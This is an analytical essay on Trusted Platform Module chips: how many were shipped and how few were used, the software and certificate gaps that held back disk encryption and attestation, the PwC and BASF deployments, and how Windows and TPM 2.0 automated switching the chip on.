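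China bans foreign TPMs, and Lenovo has sold PCs with the Hengzhi, a Chinese-designed chip that does a similar job but does not follow the Trusted Computing Group's specifications. Russia also controls imports of encryption hardware. Rules like these give PC makers a reason to leave the TPM out of machines for some countries, since switching off a foreign chip does not satisfy a ban on it. Developers who sell a program worldwide then need a way for it to work without a TPM, much as they do when some PCs arrive with the chip switched on and others with it off.

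### Would "on but unowned" have worked?

Delivering TPMs switched on but without an owner would have suited companies, because it would have removed most of the visits to desks. Companies would still have needed software that made the chip worth using.

If the chip had been shipped switched on, a home user who never took ownership would have had a PC with a permanent, unique number that programs could read, which was the complaint about the Pentium III. That number is the public half of the chip's endorsement key. The 2003 specification calls for the owner's authorisation or a person at the machine before anyone reads the key, but Segall's advice to copy the public half before taking ownership implies that in practice it stayed readable until the chip had an owner. PC makers could not simply hide it, because set-up software needs it to take ownership.

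Makers could have switched the chip on in business PCs and off in consumer PCs, and published that rule. Developers of business software could then have relied on the chip being on. This would probably have met most of the NSA's complaint with little loss of privacy, although it would have left home users without easy disk encryption.

A compromise that included home users would have had to let them use some of the chip's functions without others. Under Intel's policy for LaGrande, owners could refuse attestation and keep benefits such as stronger file encryption. Schoen suggested removing attestation from the TPM entirely and keeping sealed storage, which would still have provided major security benefits. Safford thought people worried about privacy should just turn off the endorsement key.

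A version 1.2 chip cannot seal anything until somebody takes ownership of it by setting an owner secret. If home users would not do this themselves, Windows or the PC maker had to do it for them. Whoever set the secret could also authorise identity keys, and so could turn on attestation later unless they gave the secret to the user or threw it away.

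## How many TPMs were installed and how many were used

Published counts of TPMs shipped rise from about 20 million in 2005 to over 600 million in 2012. Nobody seems to have made a comparable count of how many were used. The best estimate, from the head of a company that sold TPM software, is that 1 to 2% were in use around 2010. Better data begin in 2021, when Lansweeper, which sells software for tracking an organisation's computers, scanned about 30 million business machines. Its scans show how many workstations had a working TPM 2.0, but not how many had software that used it.

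### Chips shipped

About 20 million computers, most of them laptops, shipped with a TPM in 2005, according to the Trusted Computing Group (The Register, 2006). By July 2008, more than 100 million business PCs had one, according to *Building trust through strong digital identity* (2008), an Embedded Computing Design article by a scientist at the TPM software company Wave Systems.

Several of the other counts come from undated articles whose contents suggest when they were written. An article in Dark Reading, a security news site, cites a forecast by the market research firm IDC that nearly 250 million PCs would have shipped with TPMs by 2009. It mentions "recently publicized" attacks that recover encryption keys from a computer's memory after the power goes off, which points to 2008. Help Net Security's *Changing the status quo for security* gives a total of over 300 million and refers to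 the iPad's first 80 days on sale, so it dates from the summer of 2010 at the earliest.

A later, undated article in Dark Reading also gives a total of over 300 million. It reports that the accounting firm PwC had started a TPM rollout to 30,000 users. Wilson (2011) puts PwC at 85,000 on 20 September 2011, so the Dark Reading article is probably from 2010 or earlier in 2011. An NSA paper on the Trusted Computing Group website gives a count of over 400 million. The paper probably dates from 2011, because it describes a specification from February 2011 as recently approved. The last count appears in Computer Weekly (2012), under a headline asking whether 2012 would be the year the TPM "finally comes of age". That article looks back on a conference in February 2012 and forward to the release of Windows 8, which came out that October.

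| Date | Figure | What it covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | About 20 million | Computers shipped in that year | Trusted Computing Group, in The Register |
| 2008 | Nearly 250 million by 2009 | All PCs shipped with a TPM (forecast) | IDC, in Dark Reading |
| July 2008 | Over 100 million | Business PCs with a TPM | Embedded Computing Design; no source given |
| 2010 or 2011 | Over 300 million | All machines shipped with a TPM | Trusted Computing Group, in Dark Reading |
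| 2011 | Over 400 million | TPMs shipped in the past eight years | NSA paper; no source given |
| September 2011 | Over 500 million | PCs with the technology built in | Wilson; no source given |
| 2012 | Over 600 million | PCs with a TPM | Trusted Computing Group, in Computer Weekly |

None of these publications explains how the totals were calculated. The Trusted Computing Group could have added up the sales of its members, who made the chips and the PCs, but it also used the totals to promote the technology. The totals are reasonably consistent with each other. Going from just over 100 million in mid-2008 to just over 600 million in 2012 would take shipments of about 125 million a year.

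Two of IDC's forecasts are easy to confuse because both use the number 250 million. The one in the table is a running total, and the other is for a single year. A contributor to a cryptography mailing list quoted the single-year forecast from a 2007 Wave Systems filing in *Free Rootkit with Every New Intel Machine*. IDC expected annual shipments to grow from under 25 million in 2005 to over 250 million in 2010, which would have put a TPM in more than 90% of new desktops and laptops. If the later totals are right, actual shipments were about half that.

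A Trusted Computing Group web page, *Authentication* (2015), still put the total at more than 500 million TPMs, three years after the consortium had claimed 600 million. A December 2012 press release (Trusted Computing Group, 2012) gives a much larger number, "more than a billion", but that covers every device that uses any of the consortium's technologies, including self-encrypting hard drives that may have no TPM. For TPMs alone, the release gives only "hundreds of millions".

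All these totals, except the one for 2005, include PCs that their owners had since thrown away. If a business PC lasts four years, the machines from before mid-2008 were out of use by mid-2012, and the installed base was about 500 million rather than 600 million. The difference is small because most of the chips had shipped recently. It would grow as owners discarded more PCs, because a running total still includes them.

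### The 1 to 2% estimate

Steven Sprague, the chief executive of Wave Systems, told Dark Reading that by industry consensus no more than 1 to 2% of TPMs were actually in use. At that rate, no more than 3 to 6 million of 300 million chips were in use, and at least 294 million were not.

Sprague could not have taken the figure from a count. The same article warns that "no real mechanism exists" for finding out how many TPMs were turned on. A PC maker knew how many it had shipped but not whether buyers turned them on. A company could survey its own machines, but it had no reason to publish the result.

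It is hard to tell whether Sprague's interests would have led him to overstate or understate the number. Wave earned money when companies used their TPMs, and a low figure suited its sales pitch that customers already had the hardware and only needed to start using it. But it also showed investors that Wave had reached very little of its market after years of selling.

Wave's view of the market was also incomplete. According to the 2008 Dark Reading article, BitLocker was the most widespread use of the TPM. BitLocker came with certain editions of Windows, and a company could set it up with Microsoft's own tools without contacting Wave. Sprague may therefore have undercounted the most common kind of user.

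In September 2011, Sprague told Wilson of two large deployments: 85,000 seats at PwC and 80,000 devices at the chemical company BASF, 165,000 machines in total. Reaching even the low end of the estimate, 3 million, would have taken about 36 companies of that size, or a great many smaller ones.

Even if Sprague's estimate was too low by a factor of five, most of the chips were unused. In that case, 5 to 10% of the 300 million chips would have been in use, leaving at least 270 million unused.

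The Dark Reading article opens by restating the estimate as a claim that, by some accounts, 99% of TPMs were "left turned off". This is a different claim, because some chips were switched on but not used. The share switched on must have been at least as high as the share in use, and was probably higher, but nobody estimated it.

### The Aberdeen study and other evidence

Help Net Security reports that only a small fraction of users had activated the TPM in more than 300 million computers, citing "a study by Aberdeen Research". This looks like independent support for Sprague, although its source is unclear. The study is probably one that Aberdeen Group, a market research firm, published in early 2008 (accounts differ between February and March). The 300 million figure cannot have come from that study, because the total that year was only a little over 100 million. Either Aberdeen did a later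 study, or the article combined an old finding with a newer shipment total.

The contemporary accounts of the 2008 study do not give a percentage for activation either. Trusted Computing Blog's *State of Trusted Computing* (2008) reports only that few enterprises had activated the technology. According to Embedded Computing Design, participants in the study estimated that more than half of existing PCs already supported trusted computing. They were estimating how many PCs had the chip, which they may not have known, since Aberdeen found that awareness of the technology was low.

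Aberdeen's published percentages for use cover organisations that had already started using the TPM. SC Media's *Crypto chip* reports that four out of five of these used it for logging in and for securing the start-up sequence, and two-thirds used it for full-disk encryption. The second figure is a share "of TPM users", so it does not show that most companies were encrypting their disks with the chip. It also counts organisations rather than machines, so a firm with ten working TPMs counts as much as one with ten thousand.

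Much of the remaining testimony comes from Wave or the Trusted Computing Group. Brian Berger, a Wave executive who sat on the consortium's board, told The Register in 2006 that many companies had bought TPMs without turning them on. The Trusted Computing Group's undated white paper *Enterprise Security* acknowledges that "many organizations have not yet put this valuable security tool to work". These accounts match Sprague's, but they are not independent of Wave and the consortium it belonged to.

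The US Defense Department provides a better check. It has required a TPM in all new computers since July 2007. Neil Kittleson, who managed the NSA's trusted computing portfolio, told Radcliff in *Delayed reaction* that TPMs were in use on only a "miniscule amount of devices" across the defence network. Radcliff's article came out after Windows 8, so the purchasing rule had been in force for more than five years. If the department replaced a quarter of its PCs each year, every one would have had a TPM by then. Kittleson's admission is more credible because he had no TPM software to sell and had good reason to want the programme to look successful. But he gave no figure, and "miniscule" could mean 0.1% or 3%.

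Wilson's report from an NSA conference in September 2011 offers a small piece of evidence about what experts thought. A speaker asked everyone who believed trusted computing was ready to deploy to stand up, and nobody did, even though the room was full of people who built or promoted it.

*TPMScan* (Svenda, Dufka and colleagues, 2024) collected data on 78 TPM firmware versions from six manufacturers, mostly to look for weaknesses in how the chips generate and use keys. The machines came from volunteers, a university and a software-testing cluster, so the sample was good for finding many kinds of chip but poor for estimating how common anything is. To protect privacy, the study did not collect attestation keys or users' own data from the chips' permanent memory, which would have been some of the better evidence of whether anyone was using the chips.

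### Lansweeper's scans of business PCs

In September 2021, a week before Windows 11 came out, Lansweeper published results from an estimated 30 million Windows devices in 60,000 organisations. It wanted to know how many could upgrade automatically to Windows 11, which normally requires a TPM 2.0 that is switched on. Lansweeper repeated the analysis in 2022 and 2023. *Is Your Business Ready for Windows 11?* (Dochy, 2023) gives the 2023 results, from about 33 million devices. Hypertext quotes Lansweeper's 2022 text, and TechRadar's *Windows 11 TPM requirements will cause massive headaches for businesses* summarises the 2021 results.

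| Result | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workstations that passed the TPM test | 52.55% | About 65% | 74.80% |
| Workstations that failed it | 19.26% | About 15% | Just under 9% |
| Workstations "not TPM compatible" or with the TPM not enabled | About 28% | About 20% | 16.44% |
| Workstations with a suitable processor | 44.4% | 57.26% | 67.57% |
| Virtual workstations with TPM 2.0 enabled | 0.23% | 1.33% | No figure |
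| Physical servers that passed the TPM test | 1.49% | 2.35% | No figure |

Press reports disagree about the second and third rows. HotHardware's *New Survey Confirms Over Half Of Business PCs Can't Install Windows 11* reports 29% failing in 2021 and 19% incompatible or not enabled, the reverse of TechRadar's version. Neowin's *Huge survey of professional PCs shows majority just aren't ready* agrees with TechRadar that 19.26% failed. For 2022, BornCity's *Lansweeper Windows 11 Readyness-Test* (2022) describes 14.66% as lacking TPM support and 20.77% as failing the test or not having the chip enabled. In 2022 and 2023, Lansweeper itself labelled the larger group "not compatible or not enabled", so HotHardware probably swapped the labels.

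Lansweeper doesn't define "failure" in these reports, but it most likely means that the scan found an older TPM version, such as 1.2. If so, those chips were working, because Windows could read their version.

The third row matters most for the activation gap, but it combines workstations that have no TPM with workstations whose TPM is switched off and could be turned on in the BIOS settings in a few minutes. In 2021, the share of TPMs in the sample that were switched on was therefore between about 72%, if every workstation in that row had a dormant chip, and 100%, if none did. For 2023 the range narrows to between about 84% and 100%.

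Even the bottom of that range is far above 1 to 2%, but Sprague estimated how many chips were in use, while Lansweeper checked whether they were turned on. The samples also differ, since Lansweeper's data come from organisations that use its inventory software. They therefore leave out most home PCs and may overrepresent companies that maintain their machines well.

The processor results help explain why the TPM pass rate rose. Between 2021 and 2023, the share of workstations with a suitable processor grew by about 23 percentage points. Changing a BIOS setting can't make an old processor suitable, so that gain had to come from new machines or a change in the sample. The TPM pass rate grew by about 22 points, so new PCs could account for nearly all of the improvement, which is Dochy's explanation. Some companies probably did turn on dormant TPMs, but the pass rate could have risen this much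 even if few did.

Servers and virtual machines were far behind office workstations. Neowin reported that about 5% of physical servers failed the test in 2021 and 1.49% passed, so the scan detected no TPM in more than 90% of them. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software and has no chip of its own. The software that runs it can supply a virtual TPM, but TechRadar notes that it rarely did. The pass rate for workstations is therefore a poor guide to data centres over the same period.

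### 2025 and 2026

Lansweeper's more recent reports don't give TPM results. In the September 2025 version of the same page, Dochy (2025) reports that Windows 11 ran on 60.1% of more than 8 million business devices. By July 2026, it ran on 78.8% of the Windows devices in Lansweeper's data, according to *Windows 10 Holdouts Carry Three Times the Risk of Windows 11* (Libeer, 2026). Most of those machines must have a working TPM 2.0, although some users bypass the check and install Windows 11 without one.

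By then, unsuitable hardware was rarely an obstacle to running Windows 11. Windows 10 still ran on 16.9% of Windows clients, and Libeer found that only 2.8% of those machines, or about 0.5% of all clients, failed to meet Windows 11's hardware requirements. Libeer doesn't specify whether this includes machines with a suitable TPM that was switched off, so the figure can't be used to tell how many switched-off TPMs remain.

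Neowin's *Valve* (2026) puts the number of Windows 11 users worldwide at one billion. This suggests that about a billion TPMs are now switched on, though the number of users is not the same as the number of machines. The estimate is of the same order of magnitude as the 2012 shipment totals, but it is a much better indication of how many chips software can use.

The number of TPMs installed still does not show how many are in use, since many owners may never have encrypted their disks. An inventory tool could give a better estimate by recording whether BitLocker has tied each disk's key to the TPM, which Windows can report to an administrator. Use of attestation would be harder to count, because learning whether anyone relies on the signed reports means asking recipients what they do when a report is bad.

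## Why working TPMs had little software to use them

A company that switched on the TPMs in 10,000 laptops in 2008 would have found little software that used them. Windows could use the chips to encrypt disks, but only in its more expensive editions. A program written for one manufacturer's chip might not work with another's, and companies had no ready-made way to tell a good boot measurement from a bad one. Microsoft had filled most of the gaps inside the PC by October 2012, when Windows 8 came out. Most of the gaps that remained in November 2024 could be filled only if many manufacturers published data about their products.

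| Missing piece | What it does | What was lacking | When it arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key management | Backs up, recovers and replaces keys tied to one chip | Free tools were basic | By 2008, for companies that paid for it |
| Common programming interface | Lets one program use any maker's chip | Makers' software stacks differed | Windows 8, in 2012 |
| Certification | Confirms that a chip follows the specification | No certified chip existed | December 2009 |
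| Disk encryption | Makes a stolen disk unreadable | Only top Windows editions had BitLocker | Windows 8 Pro, in 2012 |
| Makers' certificates | Prove that a key belongs to a genuine TPM | Most chips came without one | On many TPM 2.0 chips by 2024 |
| Known good measurements | Show which boot measurements to accept | Few manufacturers published them | Still scarce in November 2024 |
| Verifier | Checks reports and admits or blocks machines | No complete product existed | Still missing in November 2024 |

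### Keys tied to one machine

A TPM key normally cannot leave its chip, so it is lost if the chip fails. If a laptop's motherboard fails, the disk may be undamaged, but the key that unlocks it is gone. BitLocker handles this with a recovery key that works without the TPM and that the company stores elsewhere. Other programs that encrypted data with TPM keys needed their own backup scheme.

A program could instead create a migratable key, which can move to another machine but is less secure. Lee-Thorp (2010) explains in *Attestation in Trusted Computing* that only the creator of such a key has reason to trust it, whereas everyone can trust a key that never leaves its chip. TPM 1.2 also offered a compromise, the certified migratable key. Its creator names an outside authority to control any move, and the chip can certify the key's properties to others. A company that wanted to use these keys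 had to run such an authority or find one it trusted.

Login keys are easier to manage than keys that encrypt data. If a laptop breaks, the company cancels the old key's certificate, creates a new key in the replacement laptop and issues a certificate for it. Nobody needs the old key again. An email encryption key is harder to replace, because years of old messages may be unreadable without it.

In 2008, Dark Reading described key management as the TPM's weak spot. As with any other encryption system, companies needed ways to enrol new keys, cancel old ones and help people who had forgotten their PINs. With a TPM, an upgrade can also change the boot measurements and leave a sealed key locked. A company that updated the firmware on 10,000 laptops without suspending BitLocker first could face thousands of requests for recovery keys the next morning.

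Microsoft offered some free tools, and many PC makers included a basic package from Wave Systems, but more powerful management could require one of Wave's paid enterprise products. Even then, TPM 1.2 was awkward to administer. Osborn and Challener note that it could protect a key only with a password and register values, so users had to type their passwords before anyone could use their keys. Version 2.0 allows combinations, such as a rule that accepts either of two people's passwords, or one that requires an administrator's smart card for making backups.

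### Programming for chips that differed

In 2003, the Trusted Computing Group published a standard for TPM software that defined functions programmers could call instead of sending raw commands to the chip. Chip makers supplied their own versions, and Pirker and Haas report that a program written for one version would not simply recompile with another. A developer whose customers owned several brands of PC therefore had to adapt and test the program for each.

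The chips also behaved differently from one another. *TCG Inside?* (Winandy, 2006) describes a test suite that Winandy and four colleagues built to check chips against the specification, and many chips failed it. Some of the faults could affect security, since non-standard error codes may reveal a chip's model to an attacker, who can then choose a suitable way to guess its passwords. The German company Sirrix later tested five chips, mostly of the older version 1.1b, and found that only two complied with the specification.

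In *The Diversity of TPMs and its Effects on Development* (2010), Shubina, Bratus and colleagues describe adding TPM support to OpenSolaris, a Sun Microsystems operating system. They had expected the work to be slow but straightforward, and hoped an existing test suite would immediately show whether the basic functions worked. But the chips supported different sets of commands, and the drivers reported missing commands in different ways, so a failed test could mean a faulty chip, a software bug or a feature the maker had left out.

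Smaller differences also took time to trace. The registers the driver used to communicate with the chip were not always in the same order. One chip returned more version information than the driver expected, and the driver rejected it. Some chips did not release their authentication sessions after certain errors. One chip in the study had only three sessions, so a few such errors could have made it unusable until someone reset it.

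Shubina and colleagues eventually got their software working on every version 1.2 chip that they knew of, so the problems were solvable, but the team had help from Sun's engineers. When they searched SourceForge, then a popular site for open-source software, they found 11 relevant TPM projects, three of which only simulated the chip. They had also heard of students who abandoned TPM projects because of technical obstacles. One website is a narrow sample, but 11 projects is very few for a chip that manufacturers had shipped in the hundreds of millions.

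The specification caused part of the trouble because it described each command in pseudocode that manufacturers could interpret differently. Some manufacturers fixed their chips with firmware updates, but others had built the code permanently into the chip. The Trusted Computing Group (2009) announced a certification programme in April 2009, and the first chip passed that December, according to its maker, Infineon (2009). Infineon's announcement also cited an IDC estimate that nearly 80 million PCs and servers had shipped with a TPM in 2008. Certification did not change those machines, so developers still had to support them or wait for customers to replace them. The TPM 2.0 specification is written in the programming language C, which leaves much less room for interpretation.

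Windows reduced the work for developers. Windows Vista added a service that let several programs share one chip without interfering with each other. Windows 8 added the Platform Crypto Provider, which Microsoft's *How Windows uses the TPM* describes as part of a common programming interface for cryptography. A program that already used this interface could keep its keys in the TPM without its developer learning the chip's commands. For certificates, an administrator could choose the TPM from a list of storage options in the Windows settings and needed no new program.

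### Which editions of Windows had BitLocker

BitLocker gave companies an obvious reason to switch on their TPMs, but many of their PCs did not have it. Microsoft's *Windows BitLocker Drive Encryption Frequently Asked Questions* lists only the Enterprise and Ultimate editions of Windows Vista as having BitLocker on desktops and laptops, and its *BitLocker Drive Encryption in Windows 7* gives the same restriction for Windows 7.

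| Version | Editions with BitLocker | Editions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Windows Vista | Enterprise, Ultimate | Business and the Home editions |
| Windows 7 | Enterprise, Ultimate | Professional and the Home editions |
| Windows 8 | Enterprise, Pro | The basic edition |

A small firm that bought business laptops with Vista Business or Windows 7 Professional could therefore have a TPM in every machine and no BitLocker. Microsoft sold the Enterprise edition of Vista through Software Assurance, a programme aimed at large customers. Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, had just called BitLocker "hugely important" when Jeffrey Wheatman, an analyst at Gartner, pointed out that leaving it out of some business editions contradicted this. InformationWeek covered his research note in *Gartner Dings Vista On BitLocker*.

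Companies with an edition that included BitLocker also had reasons to wait. Microsoft's *What is BitLocker?* says the first release of Vista could encrypt only the C: drive, so files on a second drive stayed readable. ITPro Today's *A Better BitLocker* says shortcomings in the Vista version held back its adoption. Microsoft removed the drive limit in Vista's first service pack, but it did not include BitLocker in the standard business edition of Windows until Windows 8 Pro, almost six years after it released Vista to businesses.

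### Attestation without anything to compare

Attestation required more from outside the PC than disk encryption did. A Royal Holloway paper in *Research Workshop on Challenges for Trusted Computing* (2008), the programme of the European summer school ETISS, lists the certificates it needed. An endorsement certificate confirms that the TPM is genuine, a conformance certificate confirms that its design follows the specification, and a platform certificate confirms that the PC maker has built the TPM into the machine correctly. A Privacy Certification Authority was supposed to check all three before it certified an identity key.

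In early 2008, PCs generally came without conformance and platform certificates, and Infineon was the only chip maker that supplied endorsement certificates. The Royal Holloway paper also questioned what business model would support a commercial Privacy Certification Authority. A company could avoid some of these problems by certifying its own laptops, since it knew where it had bought them, but a bank that wanted to check its customers' PCs could not do the same.

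Certificates alone would not have been enough. Suppose a company wants to keep laptops with altered start-up code off its network. A complete check goes through these steps:

1. The laptop sends its signed register values, a log of the individual measurements and the certificate for its identity key.
2. The server checks the certificate and the signature, which confirms that the values came from a genuine TPM.
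3. The server recalculates the register values from the log. If they match the signed ones, nobody has altered the log.
4. The server looks up each measurement in a list of known good ones.
5. The verifier decides whether to trust the laptop, and the network equipment admits or blocks it.

Without the list, the check ends after step 3. The server has proof that the laptop loaded a boot loader with a particular hash, but it can't determine whether that hash belongs to Microsoft's boot loader or to malware, because a genuine TPM would sign either hash. The company can admit every laptop, which provides no protection, or block them all, which makes the network unusable.

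A company could make its own list of expected measurements by recording those of each laptop when it was new. Security products can watch for later changes, and the NSA recommends this kind of monitoring. But this method treats whatever was on the laptop that first day as good, including malware, and it flags every legitimate update. A company with 20 laptop models that each get four firmware updates a year would have to investigate 80 new sets of measurements a year, with no published values to check them against.

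The list also has to cover individual measurements, because the number of possible register values grows too quickly. Ten optional components that load in a fixed order can produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different final values. A server that works from the log needs only ten hashes to recognise every combination. When a manufacturer updates one component, the list needs one new hash, whereas half of the 1,024 final values would change.

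Even with a perfect list, the company would need a verifier. Without one, the laptop with the altered boot loader could produce an accurate, signed report that would fail the check in step 4, but no program would request the report or compare it with the list. A script that only logged the bad result would leave the laptop on the network. The company needs software that creates the identity keys, requests reports regularly, downloads new measurements and blocks machines that fail.

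The NSA's open-source tool HIRS does part of this work. It combines identities, signed reports and measurements, and can alert administrators when firmware has changed. As of November 2024, it couldn't automatically load the lists that manufacturers publish or decide by itself whether to admit a machine. The Trusted Computing Group had a standard format for such lists by November 2020, so the main problem was that too few manufacturers used it.

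Secure Boot, a separate feature of PC firmware, did not have this problem. It checks programs before they run during start-up and can block untrusted ones. The NSA says the data it needs are widely available and quickly updated. One reason is that Secure Boot can identify a program by its maker's signature, so a new version signed with the same key needs no new entry. Another is that Microsoft helps manage the system and has an interest in keeping Windows PCs able to start.

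Even a complete attestation system has limits. Lee-Thorp concluded in 2010 that simply extending attestation to a running computer did not provide enough assurance and did not scale. The measurements describe programs as they were when they loaded, so if an attacker later exploits a flaw in one of them, the registers can stay the same and the laptop can still pass attestation.

Attestation worked under controlled conditions. In an NSA demonstration described by Radcliff, an infected device failed the check, the network blocked it and an administrator received an alert. The NSA had set up the devices and the server, so it could supply the correct measurements itself.

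According to Microsoft, Windows 8.1 and Windows Server 2012 R2 introduced a simpler kind of attestation. ITPro Today's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Key Attestation* explains that it lets a company's certificate authority, the server that issues its certificates, check that a private key is in a TPM the authority trusts. The check covers only where the key is stored, so it requires no list of good software. The certificate authority also acts as the verifier and can refuse to issue a certificate if the check fails.

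### PricewaterhouseCoopers and BASF

The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) avoided most of these gaps by using its TPMs for logging in. IT World Canada describes the project in an undated report from an NSA conference in Orlando. PwC's employees already had private keys and certificates on their PCs, but the keys were stored in software, and the firm knew of attack programs that could steal them. It decided to move 150,000 users to keys stored in the TPM.

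PwC had a large advantage because it already had a working certificate system. It still had to issue new certificates, install TPM drivers, and clear and enable the chips in the BIOS. Wave's tools let it do the BIOS step remotely, with administrators controlling the passwords. Boudewijn Kiljan, the PwC architect who presented the project, called the conversion fairly easy. He estimated its cost at less than half that of smart cards and a third that of USB devices.

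The size of the deployment is less certain. IT World Canada reported that PwC had moved about 35,000 users and expected to finish in about a year. Steven Sprague, Wave's chief executive, cited 85,000 seats in September 2011, but these could have been software licences, in which case PwC may have converted fewer machines by then.

BASF is a doubtful example of TPM use. Sprague told Wilson that the company was using the TPM to provide "self-encryption". But *Wave Completes 100,000 Seat Trusted Computing Deployment With BASF* (Lamandé, 2013) describes a project to manage self-encrypting drives, which encrypt data with electronics inside the drive, and does not mention TPMs. In StorageNewsletter's *Wave Systems Completes 100,000 Seat Trusted Computing Deployment*, Sprague himself refers to "more than 100,000 self-encrypting drives".

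The confusion probably arose because the Trusted Computing Group also writes a standard for these drives, so Wave could call either project "trusted computing". BASF needed Wave's server software to switch on the drives, set security rules and keep records showing that a missing laptop's data were encrypted. Its laptops may also have used their TPMs, but the published accounts don't confirm it. Excluding BASF would lower the total for the two deployments Sprague cited in 2011 from 165,000 machines with TPMs in use to at most 85,000.

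Few other companies were ready to follow PwC. At the 2011 conference where nobody stood up to call trusted computing ready to deploy, the NSA's Neil Kittleson acknowledged that few organisations had deployed it, so hardly any could confirm it was worth the cost. Sprague said that a PC equipped for trusted computing might cost about $300 more than an ordinary one. For 10,000 laptops, that is $3 million. The TPM's designers had aimed for a chip that cost a dollar or less, so most of the $300 must have gone to other things, presumably software and set-up.

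Instructions were also missing. Sprague told Wilson that no technical guide explained how to use a TPM to log in to a network switch from Cisco or Juniper, two of the largest makers, so Wave was writing its own. PwC had the resources to work through such problems with a supplier's help, but a firm with 50 laptops probably did not.

### Low value or low awareness?

John Pescatore, an analyst at Gartner, thought companies left their TPMs unused because the chips solved the wrong problem. Employees increasingly wanted to choose their own devices and applications, and he wrote that a technology for locking down users was aiming "way, way behind the duck". Adrian Lane, of the research firm Securosis, preferred desktop virtualisation, in which employees' desktops run on central servers. He accepted that dedicated hardware is harder to break into but considered it expensive, inflexible and quick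 to become outdated.

Vendors blamed a lack of awareness. Sprague told Dark Reading that in 90% of first meetings, Wave had to tell a company's executives that their PCs already contained the chip. He made the same point to eWeek when he welcomed Microsoft's support for the TPM in Windows 8. The Trusted Computing Group was still giving a similar explanation years later. Its representative Steve Hanna said at a security conference that the "only thing" stopping users was that they didn't know how to use the hardware they had (Trusted Computing Group press release, 2020).

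Aberdeen Group's 2008 study also found low awareness, which supports the vendors. Sprague's 90% figure is weaker evidence, because Wave was mostly meeting companies that had not yet used their TPMs. The figure also doesn't show what those companies did after Wave told them.

The US Defense Department is the best evidence against the vendors' claim that customers were unaware of TPMs. Its own purchasing rule required the chips, and the NSA had promoted the technology and built systems with it, so the department could hardly have been unaware of them. Yet very few of its devices used them. The experts who stayed in their seats in 2011 also knew what a TPM was.

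Barnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, shows how a company could solve its main problem without a TPM. After an unencrypted laptop disappeared in 2008, the group required self-encrypting drives in new laptops. Radcliff reports that these encrypted a disk in minutes, while the group's older software took 36 hours. Barnabas turned to its TPMs only after nearly all of its 1,280 laptops had the new drives. By then, the TPMs could add less protection, because a thief could no longer read those disks.

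Barnabas and BASF clearly valued disk encryption. Many companies wanted the protection a TPM could help provide but bought it in another form. PwC already had a certificate system and found the TPM cheaper than the alternatives. These cases suggest that the chip's value depended mainly on the software a company already owned or could easily buy.

Pescatore and Lane were therefore closer to the truth about large organisations in 2011, although their reasons were too broad. The spread of personal devices doesn't explain why companies left TPMs switched off in the PCs they were still buying. Security flaws in the chips don't explain much either. The researcher Christopher Tarnovsky broke into an Infineon TPM in 2010, but the attack took months and a specialised microscope, so it hardly changed the risk from an ordinary laptop thief.

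Awareness probably mattered more for small firms and home users, who had nobody to investigate the chip for them. But awareness matters only when someone has to choose to use the TPM. PwC's employees did not need to know about the chip, because the IT department had set it up and it worked in the background. Hanna's explanation also fails for attestation, because even a well-informed administrator could not obtain measurements that manufacturers had never published.

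### What uses TPMs now

Pirker and Haas wrote in 2024 that few applications used a TPM and that few people knew their computer had one. This was an informed judgement, since they examined chips and programming libraries and did not count applications. It also understates the TPM's role, because most TPM use now happens inside the operating system, where people don't notice it.

Windows Hello, which lets people sign in with a PIN, face or fingerprint, can keep its keys in the TPM. Credential Guard, another Windows feature, protects the login credentials a PC uses on a company network. The US Defense Department requires Credential Guard to use the TPM on Windows machines joined to a central directory. BitLocker remains the best-known use of the TPM. On Linux, tools in systemd, the software that starts and manages most Linux systems, can seal the standard disk encryption system's key to the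 TPM, with an optional PIN.

Programmers have more choice than in 2010. Pirker and Haas describe five open-source libraries for TPM 2.0, including an official one that most Linux distributions provide, though it needed some changes to build on Windows. The chips still differ, but the differences are easier to work around. Every chip they tested could protect its communications with 128-bit AES encryption, but only some could use 256-bit, so a developer who wants to support every PC can choose 128-bit.

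Certificates have also become more available. Pirker and Haas found endorsement certificates stored in many of the chips they tested, though one Intel TPM had none. Some manufacturers now supply platform certificates for business PCs and servers, but the NSA warns that buyers may have to request them when they order.

Companies now use attestation mostly for narrower checks, such as confirming that a login key is in a genuine TPM. Some security products also assess boot measurements, and some games' anti-cheat software uses attestation. The NSA wants new machines to prove their identity and integrity automatically the first time they connect to a network. But in November 2024 it judged that several of the necessary parts did not exist or did not work together well enough.

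The NSA has been cautious about requiring more of these uses because it believes that some could disable too many devices for certain missions. If a verifier wrongly rejected 0.5% of a company's 10,000 laptops each morning, 50 people would start the day unable to work. The company would probably stop blocking laptops and only record the failures, at least until manufacturers published enough measurements to make false alarms rare.

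## How Windows and TPM 2.0 made switching on automatic

Setting up a TPM 1.2 chip required opening the BIOS menu, restarting the PC, and creating and keeping an owner password. Microsoft, the Trusted Computing Group and the PC makers removed these steps one at a time. By late 2016, a person who bought a new model of Windows PC normally did not have to set up the TPM. People who built their own PCs waited longer for this change, and many first heard of the TPM in 2021, when they found they could not install Windows 11.

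| Change | What the user did before | What the user did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware interface for Windows Vista | Found the TPM settings in the BIOS menu and changed them | Pressed a key at one restart, then set and saved an owner password |
| Version 1.20 of the interface (2011) | Pressed the key on every PC | Nothing at the restart, if the PC maker had waived the key press |
| Windows 8 (2012) | Ran a wizard to set the owner password | Nothing, if the chip was on or the maker had waived the key press |
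| Windows 10 version 1607 (2016) | Kept the owner password or left it with Windows | Nothing, because Windows no longer keeps it |
| Microsoft's rule for new PC models (July 2016) | Turned on the chip, on some PCs | Nothing, because the chip arrives switched on |
| Windows 11 version 24H2 (2024) | Turned on disk encryption, on many PCs | Signed in with a Microsoft, work or school account |

### One key press instead of a BIOS menu

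Before Vista, PC makers treated a person's ability to open and navigate the BIOS menu as proof that the person was at the machine. Ke thought this was a reasonable guard against malware, since it is harder to trick someone into opening a BIOS menu than into clicking on a video. But Windows could not guide anyone through the menu because every model had a different one, so a Vista wizard could at most have referred people to the motherboard manual.

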